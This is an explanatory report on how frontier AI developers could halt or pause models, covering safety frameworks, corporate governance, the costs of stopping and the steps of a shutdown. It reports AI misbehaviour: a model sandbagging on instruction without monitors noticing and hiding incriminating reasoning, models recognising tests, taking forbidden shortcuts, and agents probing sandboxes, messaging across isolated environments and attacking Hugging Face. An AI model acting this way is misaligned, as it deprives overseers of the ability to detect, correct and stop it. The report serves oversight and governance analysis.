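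The idea spread to the rest of the industry in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Their frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) cited the Preparedness Framework as part of the company's progress. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists conditions for halting development as a common element of companies' policies. However, the Seoul commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for a company that abandoned them.

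In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It replaces the fixed protections required at each level with a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review.

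One of Anthropic's reasons was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were prioritizing competitiveness, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the announcement. The other was that the company might be unable to meet its own higher requirements. The think tank RAND had concluded that protecting a model's weights against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model needed such protection, and it could not have ended the pause on its own.

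Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, partly because he felt some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He accepted that people had come to see the policy as a promise to pause even if rivals did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

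Critics thought the original pledge really had been unconditional. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argued that if the pledge had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that into the policy, and called the change from an unconditional commitment to a conditional one "of course massive". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any safety commitment from a laboratory worthless. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

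A promise that a company can't keep is a poor safeguard, and admitting this is better than quietly ignoring the promise. But a pledge to pause matters most when pausing hurts the company and rivals carry on, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge in that situation. The change also shows that a written threshold does little to bind the company that wrote it, since Anthropic could remove the duty to pause before any model had triggered it.

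Anthropic revised the policy in April 2026 to clarify that it remained free to pause. Later that month, another revision let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has a separate appendix for commitments that depend on competitors. When the company delayed its next model in November, the policy permitted the delay but no threshold required it.

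### Stopping a model that is already running

The other large developers have made narrower promises. The table gives the 2025 versions for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each company judges for itself whether the trigger has occurred.

| Developer | Trigger | Response | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An ability at the Critical threshold | Halt development | Ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards; a rival's release can lower the standard |
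| Anthropic | None that requires a stop | Publish risk reports and a safety roadmap | Free to pause; expects to do so only with a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests show a model nearing a dangerous ability, and available protections may not suffice | A response plan, which may put deployment or development on hold | The hold is optional |
| Meta | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts | Doesn't apply if other tools already make the attack possible |
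| xAI | An imminent catastrophe involving its systems | May temporarily shut a system down | Only if letting it run would unjustifiably raise the risk |

Because Meta's threshold includes the word "uniquely", whether a model crosses it depends partly on what competitors have released. If a competitor has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model no longer enables anything new. Under this wording, the first company to cross the threshold would have to stop, but later ones might not have to.

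Most of these responses concern building or releasing a model. Perez finds that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running, and OpenAI's text supports him. OpenAI says that if it has reasonable evidence that a deployed model's safeguards aren't working, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It doesn't mention switching the model off in the meantime. xAI's clause comes closest to an exception, but it lets the company act without requiring it to.

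OpenAI's internal rules now go further than its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that watch training runs and tests in which a powerful model uses tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the staff on duty. Unless they conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By November the company also had a central control that could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Perez's criticism therefore applies more to what OpenAI has promised in its framework than to what it can do. The difference still matters because a company can change an internal procedure more easily and with less notice than a published framework.

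### When the tests run out

A developer that intended to honor its threshold would still need to know when it had crossed it. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, and one would be hard to build because evaluators usually write problems whose answers they know or can check. A very good system would get all of those problems right, and so would a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, so both would get the same score.

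OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that a model has at least the tested ability, but not how much more it has. The score could also have overstated Astra's ability, because the flaws were public and the model might have seen them in training. OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. With so few flaws, each one counts for five percentage points. During the test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

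Security experts then directed Astra at a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer underneath, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded from all of this that Astra was Critical. The definition requires such attacks on "many" critical systems, and the company had published detailed results for only a few. OpenAI was probably right to apply the label as a precaution, but a company that wanted to avoid it could have used the same wording to justify doing so.

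Tests of general ability have also become too easy to measure the most capable models reliably. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, or about two working days. By then one Anthropic model had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Longer tests are expensive because somebody has to do the tasks first to time them. One human attempt at each of 30 month-long tasks would take two and a half years of skilled work, and models would have improved long before the test was ready.

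A low score is even harder to interpret than a perfect one. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or instructions may later reveal more ability. A model may fail only because the testers didn't find the right approach. It may also recognize the test, and could then behave differently than it would in real work. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety evaluations that it thought somebody was testing it.

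OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that when researchers told the model to underperform on purpose, it did so without the company's monitors noticing. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which those monitors read, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. OpenAI found no sign overall that Astra was more inclined to break rules than the previous model. Still, the experiment is a more direct warning that if a model did choose to hide an ability, the company might not catch it.

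This makes good results hard to trust as well. OpenAI set traps for its models by giving them very hard hacking tasks with an easier but forbidden way to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried the forbidden way in 56% of tests, and Astra tried it in none. Astra may be better behaved or better at spotting traps, and either would produce the same score. According to the independent investigators whom Perez cites, the Hugging Face agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer that graded them worked.

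Ability also grows gradually, even when it grows quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models solved 27% of a set of practice hacking challenges in August 2025 and 76% in November. The models became much more useful to an attacker somewhere between those scores, but nobody could say on which day. Each new version is only somewhat better than the one the company has already accepted, so there is never an obvious moment to stop. If the company tests only before major releases, it may find that a model crossed the threshold weeks or months earlier.

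### False alarms and missed alarms

With evidence this uncertain, a developer has to choose how strong a warning it will act on. If it demands near certainty, it will miss dangerous models, and if it acts on weak evidence, it will often stop for harmless ones.

Suppose *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, *F* is the cost of stopping for a harmless model, and *M* is the cost of continuing with a dangerous one. If stopping would prevent the harm, it is the better choice on average when

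*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a real danger would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should stop whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. It should therefore expect most of its stops to be false alarms.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 saved copies of its models, ten of which are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones. It will flag nine dangerous models and 99 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the alarms are real. If the company made the test sensitive enough to catch 99% of the dangerous models, and this meant flagging 30% of the harmless ones, false alarms would triple to 297.

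At 8%, each alarm is still far above the 1% threshold, so the company should stop every time, even though about eleven alarms in twelve are false. The company may disagree, because it would lose revenue and its place in the race by stopping for a false alarm, while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. If it counts only a tenth of that harm as its own, its threshold under the formula rises to about 9%, and it will ignore all 108 alarms. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or careless. Repeated false alarms would make the problem worse, because staff would learn that warnings are usually false, much as pilots learn from safe landings to ignore the go-around rule.

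By the same calculation, small stops are easier to justify than large ones. Pausing one research task for an hour disrupts little work, so it makes sense even when danger is unlikely. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works on this basis. The company applies the same idea to Astra's customers and accepts that its monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A developer will want much stronger evidence before halting a frontier training run for months, so more serious stops are likely to come later.

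### Triggers that would come earlier

One response is to watch how much AI speeds up AI research, because that speedup could take a model from harmless to uncontrollable while the company is still testing it. OpenAI already has thresholds for this. A model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the only specific safeguard OpenAI then requires is tighter security. Critical means fully automated research, which OpenAI would recognize by either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

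The second of these signs would arrive very late. OpenAI estimates that at five times the 2024 pace, a new generation of models might take four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would have built about three more generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the line, and would have made as much progress as it made in 15 months at the 2024 pace. The first sign could come sooner, but there is no agreed test for a superhuman scientist. The near doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic would fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, though the two companies may measure progress from different starting points.

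A lower trigger would avoid much of this delay. A company could commit to stopping development and reviewing its safeguards when the pace of progress had doubled, or when AI was directing some stated share of its research. Much of the evidence could come from the company's own records of who did what. This evidence would also be harder for a model to fake than exam results, because the model would have to do worse at the work its developer uses every day. But researchers disagree about how much of a speedup to attribute to AI, and a company trying to automate its research would be promising to stop just as it succeeded.

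Another approach reverses the burden of proof, so that work stops unless somebody can show it is safe to continue. OpenAI did this in part in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August the company announced it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, and it began to tighten its controls. It reached a firm conclusion 25 days later. A rule that required proof of danger would have left the older protections in place for those 25 days.

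OpenAI has since made the approach more general. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Under this rule, an inconclusive test no longer counts in a model's favor, so a developer gains nothing by testing badly and a model gains less by hiding what it can do.

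Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on whether the argument is good enough. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) had announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They could expose a weak safety case, but their job is only to assess.

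The standard of proof is also hard to set. If a company accepts weak arguments, the review becomes a formality. But a company that demands proof nobody can supply has promised to stop indefinitely, and it may rewrite the rule before it has to obey it. Anthropic made such a demand when it required security that RAND thought no company could achieve alone.

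## Who inside a company can order a stop, and what holds them back

A company's leaders make the final decision under every developer's safety framework. Stopping needs no special legal procedure. A chief executive can halt a training run or withdraw a model by instructing staff, and the board of directors can order the same even if the chief executive objects. Shareholders don't vote on the decision, although at some companies they can later replace the directors who allowed it.

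| Developer | Who can order a stop | Who can overrule or remove them | What directors owe shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or board; for releases, also the foundation's safety committee | The foundation's board | Nothing on safety and security questions, where only the mission counts |
| Anthropic | Chief executive or board | A trust that elects most directors; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | A balance between their interests and a public purpose |
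| Google | Chief executive or board of Alphabet, its parent | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold roughly half the votes | The ordinary duties |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | In practice nobody, since he holds most of the votes | The ordinary duties |
| xAI | Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns it | In practice nobody, for the same reason | The ordinary duties |

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI could each order a stop without losing their jobs, or refuse one that everyone else in the company wanted. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and can pause the laboratory's work only as long as Pichai agrees. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

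### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In October 2025 it restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments.

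Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not what the decision would cost stockholders. No other large developer has such a rule.

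The foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce a risk. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that this power includes halting a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The terms don't let either attorney general order a stop, so a halt by the committee would still be OpenAI's own decision.

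The terms mention halting releases but not halting training. The committee has a contractual right to approve OpenAI's actions on safety and security, which might cover a training run. OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained how broadly it reads those words, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had objected. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models were delayed or for how long, so the delays may have had little effect on the company.

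Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee could handle a harder case. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that they had staff to oversee the company. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, although the terms required a second within a year of the restructuring. The foundation's board is therefore a poor backup for the company's, because directors who misjudge a model in one role will probably misjudge it in the other.

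The foundation's control also depends on a special class of stock, which its board can give up after 21 days' notice to California. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and the coalition has asked it to confirm that the foundation's and the committee's powers would survive the listing.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answer to the public. The company created the trust to address this lack of accountability.

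The trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, they can elect and remove a majority of the board. They don't run the company, so to force a stop on an unwilling chief executive they would have to find directors prepared to order one, appoint them, and wait for the new majority to act. That might work for a model due for release in six months, but it would be far too slow for one that is already misbehaving.

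Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust is more like an ordinary good-governance body than an AI safety body. If he is right, a stop that the founders opposed would probably fail even if the trustees wanted it.

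The arrangement can survive the departure of some founders, but not most. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days in the entity that holds their share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share is worth nothing. The trust would then have much more power.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Before the listing, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complained that public shareholders would have "zero voice" in running the company. That is a slight exaggeration, since they have votes, but the founders can always outvote them. This control helps with a voluntary stop, because investors who dislike the decision can sell their shares but can't replace the people who made it. The risk is that the decision depends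 on the judgement of seven people who each own a lot of stock.

### Whether shareholders could sue

Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and most other large US companies, gives directors broad discretion, though they sometimes say the law obliges them to maximize profit. Under the business judgment rule, courts there won't second-guess a decision, even if it loses money, as long as the directors inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal conflict. An ordinary company's board could defend a stop by pointing to the lawsuits, lost customers and ruined reputation that would follow a disaster.

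Such a board would have a weaker legal defense if it said shareholders' interests didn't matter. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defense at the classified-advertising company Craigslist, partly because its controlling owners had justified it as a way to keep the site from being run for profit. The board's safest explanation for a stop is therefore that it protects the company, even if the directors care more about protecting everyone else.

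Directors of public benefit corporations have more protection. They meet their duty to balance interests if they are informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement would approve their decision. But a listing makes them easier to sue. Shareholders normally need 2% of the stock between them to enforce the balancing duty, but at a listed company $2 million worth is enough if that is less. Two percent of Anthropic's outstanding shares was worth about $25 billion after the first day of trading, so the listing lowered the threshold roughly 12,000-fold. Such a suit would probably fail if Anthropic had documented its reasons, but it would still take up executives' time and expose internal records.

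Closing the company for good is legally different from halting its work. To dissolve a Delaware corporation, the board normally needs the approval of shareholders with a majority of the votes. At Anthropic, the founders' share should be enough to provide that majority.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

A frontier developer's board has tried once to use its authority against the chief executive, and it lost.

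On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no details. Their legal authority was clear. The nonprofit controlled the business, investors had no seats on its board, and the company had warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Brockman, who lost his position as chair, resigned the same day.

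Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and learned of the decision minutes before the public did. It could not vote the directors out, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology. By Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's approximately 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed it too. Many employees had expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which the crisis put in doubt.

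Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not make anyone work for his replacement. If nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, the work would have continued there, outside the nonprofit's control. The board also weakened its position by refusing to explain its decision, so employees had to choose sides without being able to assess the accusation against a leader they knew.

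OpenAI's board replaced the chief executive, Sam Altman, but never ordered a halt to research. People sometimes describe this as a failed attempt to shut the company down. WilmerHale, a law firm hired to review the events, concluded in 2024 that the decision resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The dispute therefore involved safety to some extent, but nobody was arguing over whether a particular model was too dangerous to continue.

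This makes it hard to know what staff would do in a real emergency. They might support a board that showed them evidence of danger, especially if their own colleagues had found it. But a long stop would threaten their shares and their work more than a new chief executive did, and rivals would be just as eager to hire them.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that OpenAI and Microsoft would resist if Altman tried to close the company, and the 2023 board crisis supports part of that prediction. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft still couldn't remove him. The directors would have to do it, and on a safety question they must consider only the mission. But the 2023 board had a similar duty and gave in within five days.

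### What stopping would cost the company

Even leaders with secure authority to order a stop may decide against it if they count only their own company's share of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stop costs $20 billion whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous, and would prevent a catastrophe costing the world $2 trillion, of which the company would bear $200 billion. Stopping is worthwhile for the world if the risk of catastrophe is above 1% ($20 billion ÷ $2 trillion), but for the company only if it is above 10% ($20 billion ÷ $200 billion). At a risk of 5%, a stop would save the world an expected $100 billion but the company only $10 billion, so a company that followed its own finances would continue.

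The real gap could be larger or smaller. Part of the company's $20 billion would be sales that went to rivals, a loss to the company but not to the world. Insurance would normally narrow the gap, because an insurer charges more for riskier conduct, but Anthropic warned investors that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure. But executives would suffer in a global catastrophe like everybody else, and they may care about other people's lives for non-financial reasons.

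These numbers can be compared with Anthropic's actual revenue, which was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, or about $1.3 billion a week. At that rate, withdrawing every model for 15 weeks would cost about $20 billion in sales. Delaying a training run costs no sales at first, because customers keep paying for the older models. This is a good reason to expect companies to delay training more readily than they withdraw products.

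Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts its future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion, and Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that these commitments include at least $110 billion for Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business. The SpaceX agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. If Anthropic shut down its models, it would still be paying that to the owner of xAI, one of its rivals.

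Many of these costs are fixed, but Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models. The company acknowledges that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

It could nevertheless afford a stop of several months, though a much longer one would bankrupt it. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the listing and a private share sale raised another $107.3 billion. If all $800 billion came due evenly over five years, which is probably faster than the real schedule, the company would owe $160 billion a year and could pay for almost 18 months of computing with no revenue.

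OpenAI was less able to absorb a long stop when Altman last gave comparable figures. In November 2025 he put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, against annualized revenue of a little over $20 billion. Meeting those commitments already depended on rapid growth, which a long stop would have interrupted. Alphabet had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025 and Meta about $200 billion, mostly from advertising. They could halt frontier training and keep most of their income, so fear of insolvency can't be the main reason for their reluctance to stop.

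Share prices may matter more than cash. The National reports that Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, counting shares it has yet to issue. If news of a stop cut that value by a tenth, shareholders would lose $175 billion, far more than the lost sales. Even if a catastrophe would make their shares worthless, they would lose less on average by continuing until the risk of one exceeded 10%.

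The founders are shareholders too. Amodei's stake, which includes some options, was worth nearly $24 billion that day, so the same fall would cost him about $2.4 billion on paper. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which should weaken their personal motive to avoid a stop, though they could still regret losing money they planned to donate.

Anthropic also told investors that it competes by using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz took the prospectus as a sign that the company would not slow development on its own. The following month, Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks, so that reading was too strong, at least for a delay that short. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, still saw a basic conflict in the company asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous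 AI while acknowledging "that capability could outpace safety".

### Giving workers the authority to stop

In some hazardous industries, people well below the chief executive can halt dangerous work. This is called stop-work authority, and it exists because the person who first notices a danger is often not a manager.

On 6 August 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leak in a corroded pipe. Managers and firefighters kept the unit running for more than two hours while they looked for a way to repair it. The pipe then ruptured, and a cloud of hydrocarbon vapor surrounded 19 employees, who all escaped. The vapor caught fire, and about 15,000 people nearby sought medical care for the effects of the smoke.

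Before the 2012 fire at its refinery in Richmond, California, Chevron already allowed any employee to stop unsafe work. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the fire and found that such a policy can fail because workers may think the decision belongs to someone more senior, hesitate to delay a job, or fear punishment.

California responded in 2017 with a rule that divides the authority to stop work into three parts. Any refinery employee or contractor may refuse a task that could reasonably lead to death or serious injury. Anyone may also recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge of a unit. That operator may shut the unit down, partly or completely, without asking a manager. Because an abrupt halt at a refinery can itself be dangerous, the rule gives the final decision to the operator, who is qualified and nearby, and the company can't take that authority away.

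AI staff have no equivalent legal right. Perez finds that US state AI laws impose duties such as reporting and assessment but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to do so, but an employee who reports a danger still has to wait for someone else to act on it.

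OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts is the closest equivalent to the refinery operator's authority. The company adopted it after an incident in which people noticed warnings and carried on. According to Not For Private Gain, one team saw agents exchanging messages across supposedly separate environments as early as May 2026 but didn't understand the significance. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within a week.

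Stop-work authority would probably not have helped in May, because nobody yet saw a reason to use it. It might have helped in late June, when the responders could have halted one test without losing much. They seem to have asked whether they were required to stop, and a rule making stopping the default would have changed the answer.

Individual engineers can order only small stops, because no company will let one engineer cancel a training run that costs billions. Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard* (2023) that the whole organization has to be prepared for larger stops. He was considering plans in which a laboratory uses each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and stops whenever it can't. He thought such a plan needs everyone with power in the company to treat being ready to stop as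 one of their main jobs.

Arnold included the engineers who do the hardest intellectual work, because they could take what they know to another company. The events at OpenAI eight months later showed how much power employees have when they threaten to leave together. A company could decide in advance whether to keep paying researchers during a stop, what other work to give them, and how much of the evidence to show them. These arrangements cost little compared with training a model, and they would be difficult to improvise while rivals were offering the researchers jobs.

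### Whether a company should close itself

Some critics think a frontier developer should go further and shut down now. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a 2026 essay, proposes that any one such company close and announce that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe. Its author thinks governments would find it hard to ignore a company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars over a danger it had been warning about, and that rivals might see the sacrifice as a sign that they could coordinate. The author admits that a shutdown probably wouldn't bring about regulation by itself, but considers it a better bet than racing ahead while doing some safety research.

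One reader objected that shareholders would have to agree, that employees might band together to take over the company, and that competitors could hire its staff and buy its technology. Another expected the US government to demand the company's weights and chips for national security. A third imagined a rival's chief executive advertising that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and that his own company had a technique for building it safely.

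Shareholders are less of an obstacle at Anthropic than they seem, because its founders can outvote the rest. Creditors may be a bigger problem. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments can't simply delete its weights and close, because the weights are probably its most valuable asset and creditors could go to court to stop it. If the company became insolvent, a court might approve a sale of the weights to the highest bidder.

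Nobody in the discussion could name a company that had chosen to close because its product was too dangerous. Some companies have dropped a harmful product, as the pharmacy chain CVS did in 2014 when it stopped selling tobacco. CVS gave up about $2 billion a year, but that was less than 2% of its revenue, whereas a frontier developer such as Anthropic would give up almost everything it sells. One reader put the chance that the board of OpenAI or Anthropic would vote to shut down at under 5%, and the author also thought it very unlikely.

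Several readers preferred a partial stop, in which a company stops training more capable models but continues to sell and improve the ones it has. The essay suggests spending the whole budget on safety research and coordination until the money runs out. Either approach would keep the researchers together, and continued sales would let the company pay its creditors for a time. Anthropic's leaders could order this without a shareholder vote, and the company has the money to begin. Its income would depend on how long customers kept paying without more capable models.

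## Carrying out a stop in training, in deployment and beyond the company's servers

After a company's leaders order a stop, several teams have to carry it out, and other companies have to do some of the work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that nobody has a single button for this. A company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs across many of them. A complete stop takes at least six steps.

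| Step | Who performs it | What it leaves running | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the training job | Engineers who manage the run | Older models, other jobs, and any program the model has launched elsewhere | Yes, from the last saved copy |
| Withdraw public access | The team that runs the app and API, and cloud companies that resell the model | Internal use, and whatever customers' agents have already set in motion | Yes |
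| End internal use | Research and infrastructure teams | Copies and derived models that nobody has listed | Yes, one job at a time |
| Revoke accounts and permissions | Security staff, and outside companies for accounts on their systems | The model itself, with less reach | Yes, by issuing new ones |
| Secure or delete the weights | The few staff who control the storage | Stolen or published copies | Securing, yes; deleting, only by training again |
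| Cut power to the machines | The data center's operator, often another company | Copies at other sites | Yes, because the weights survive on disk |

Ending a training job is usually the easiest step. An engineer cancels it through the software that assigns work to the chips. This works even if the run spans several data centers, because one company still coordinates all of it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Google had already trained models across multiple data centers.

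Withdrawing public access can also be quick. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 took about 90 minutes. Ending internal use is slower because a model may be writing code, taking tests and helping to train other models at once. Stopping it completely requires a full list of these jobs and of any models derived from it.

Agents work through accounts that give them access to files, code and other companies' services. Security staff can revoke accounts on the developer's systems within minutes, but only the other companies can cancel accounts on theirs. A capable agent may also have created accounts that nobody knows about.

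A company can secure its weights by moving them to storage that very few people can open and removing all other copies. Deleting the weights prevents a restart, but it also destroys some of the best evidence of what went wrong, and a company that keeps its code and data could still train a similar model. Cutting the power is even cruder because it would also stop the monitoring software and any unrelated work on the same machines.

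The order of the steps in a shutdown matters. If staff first cut a dangerous model's network connections, it can't reach any new systems while they save its logs and look for copies. They should delete the weights last, if at all.

### Partial stops

A developer can also restrict a model without withdrawing it. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group and widens access only if nothing goes wrong, so that a withdrawal in the early stages affects few people. Restricted access excludes some users or withholds some of the model's abilities. Throttling limits how much the model can do, for example by capping the number of requests, the number of agents running at once or the time each agent may spend on a task.

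Some evidence suggests that such limits reduce risk. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that the longer OpenAI's agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe the limits of their test environment. A cap on working time would therefore have made the test safer, but OpenAI allowed long runs because it wanted to measure the model's maximum capability. In a later experiment, running the model with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

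Other controls can interrupt individual pieces of work. For long internal sessions, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause the model and alert its user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false. This takes little effort, but the user deciding whether to continue also wants the task finished. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. According to Axios, MuleSoft claims the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

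After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each job separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for more secure environments, and that safety research would move into them first.

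### Detection, attribution and halt at Hugging Face

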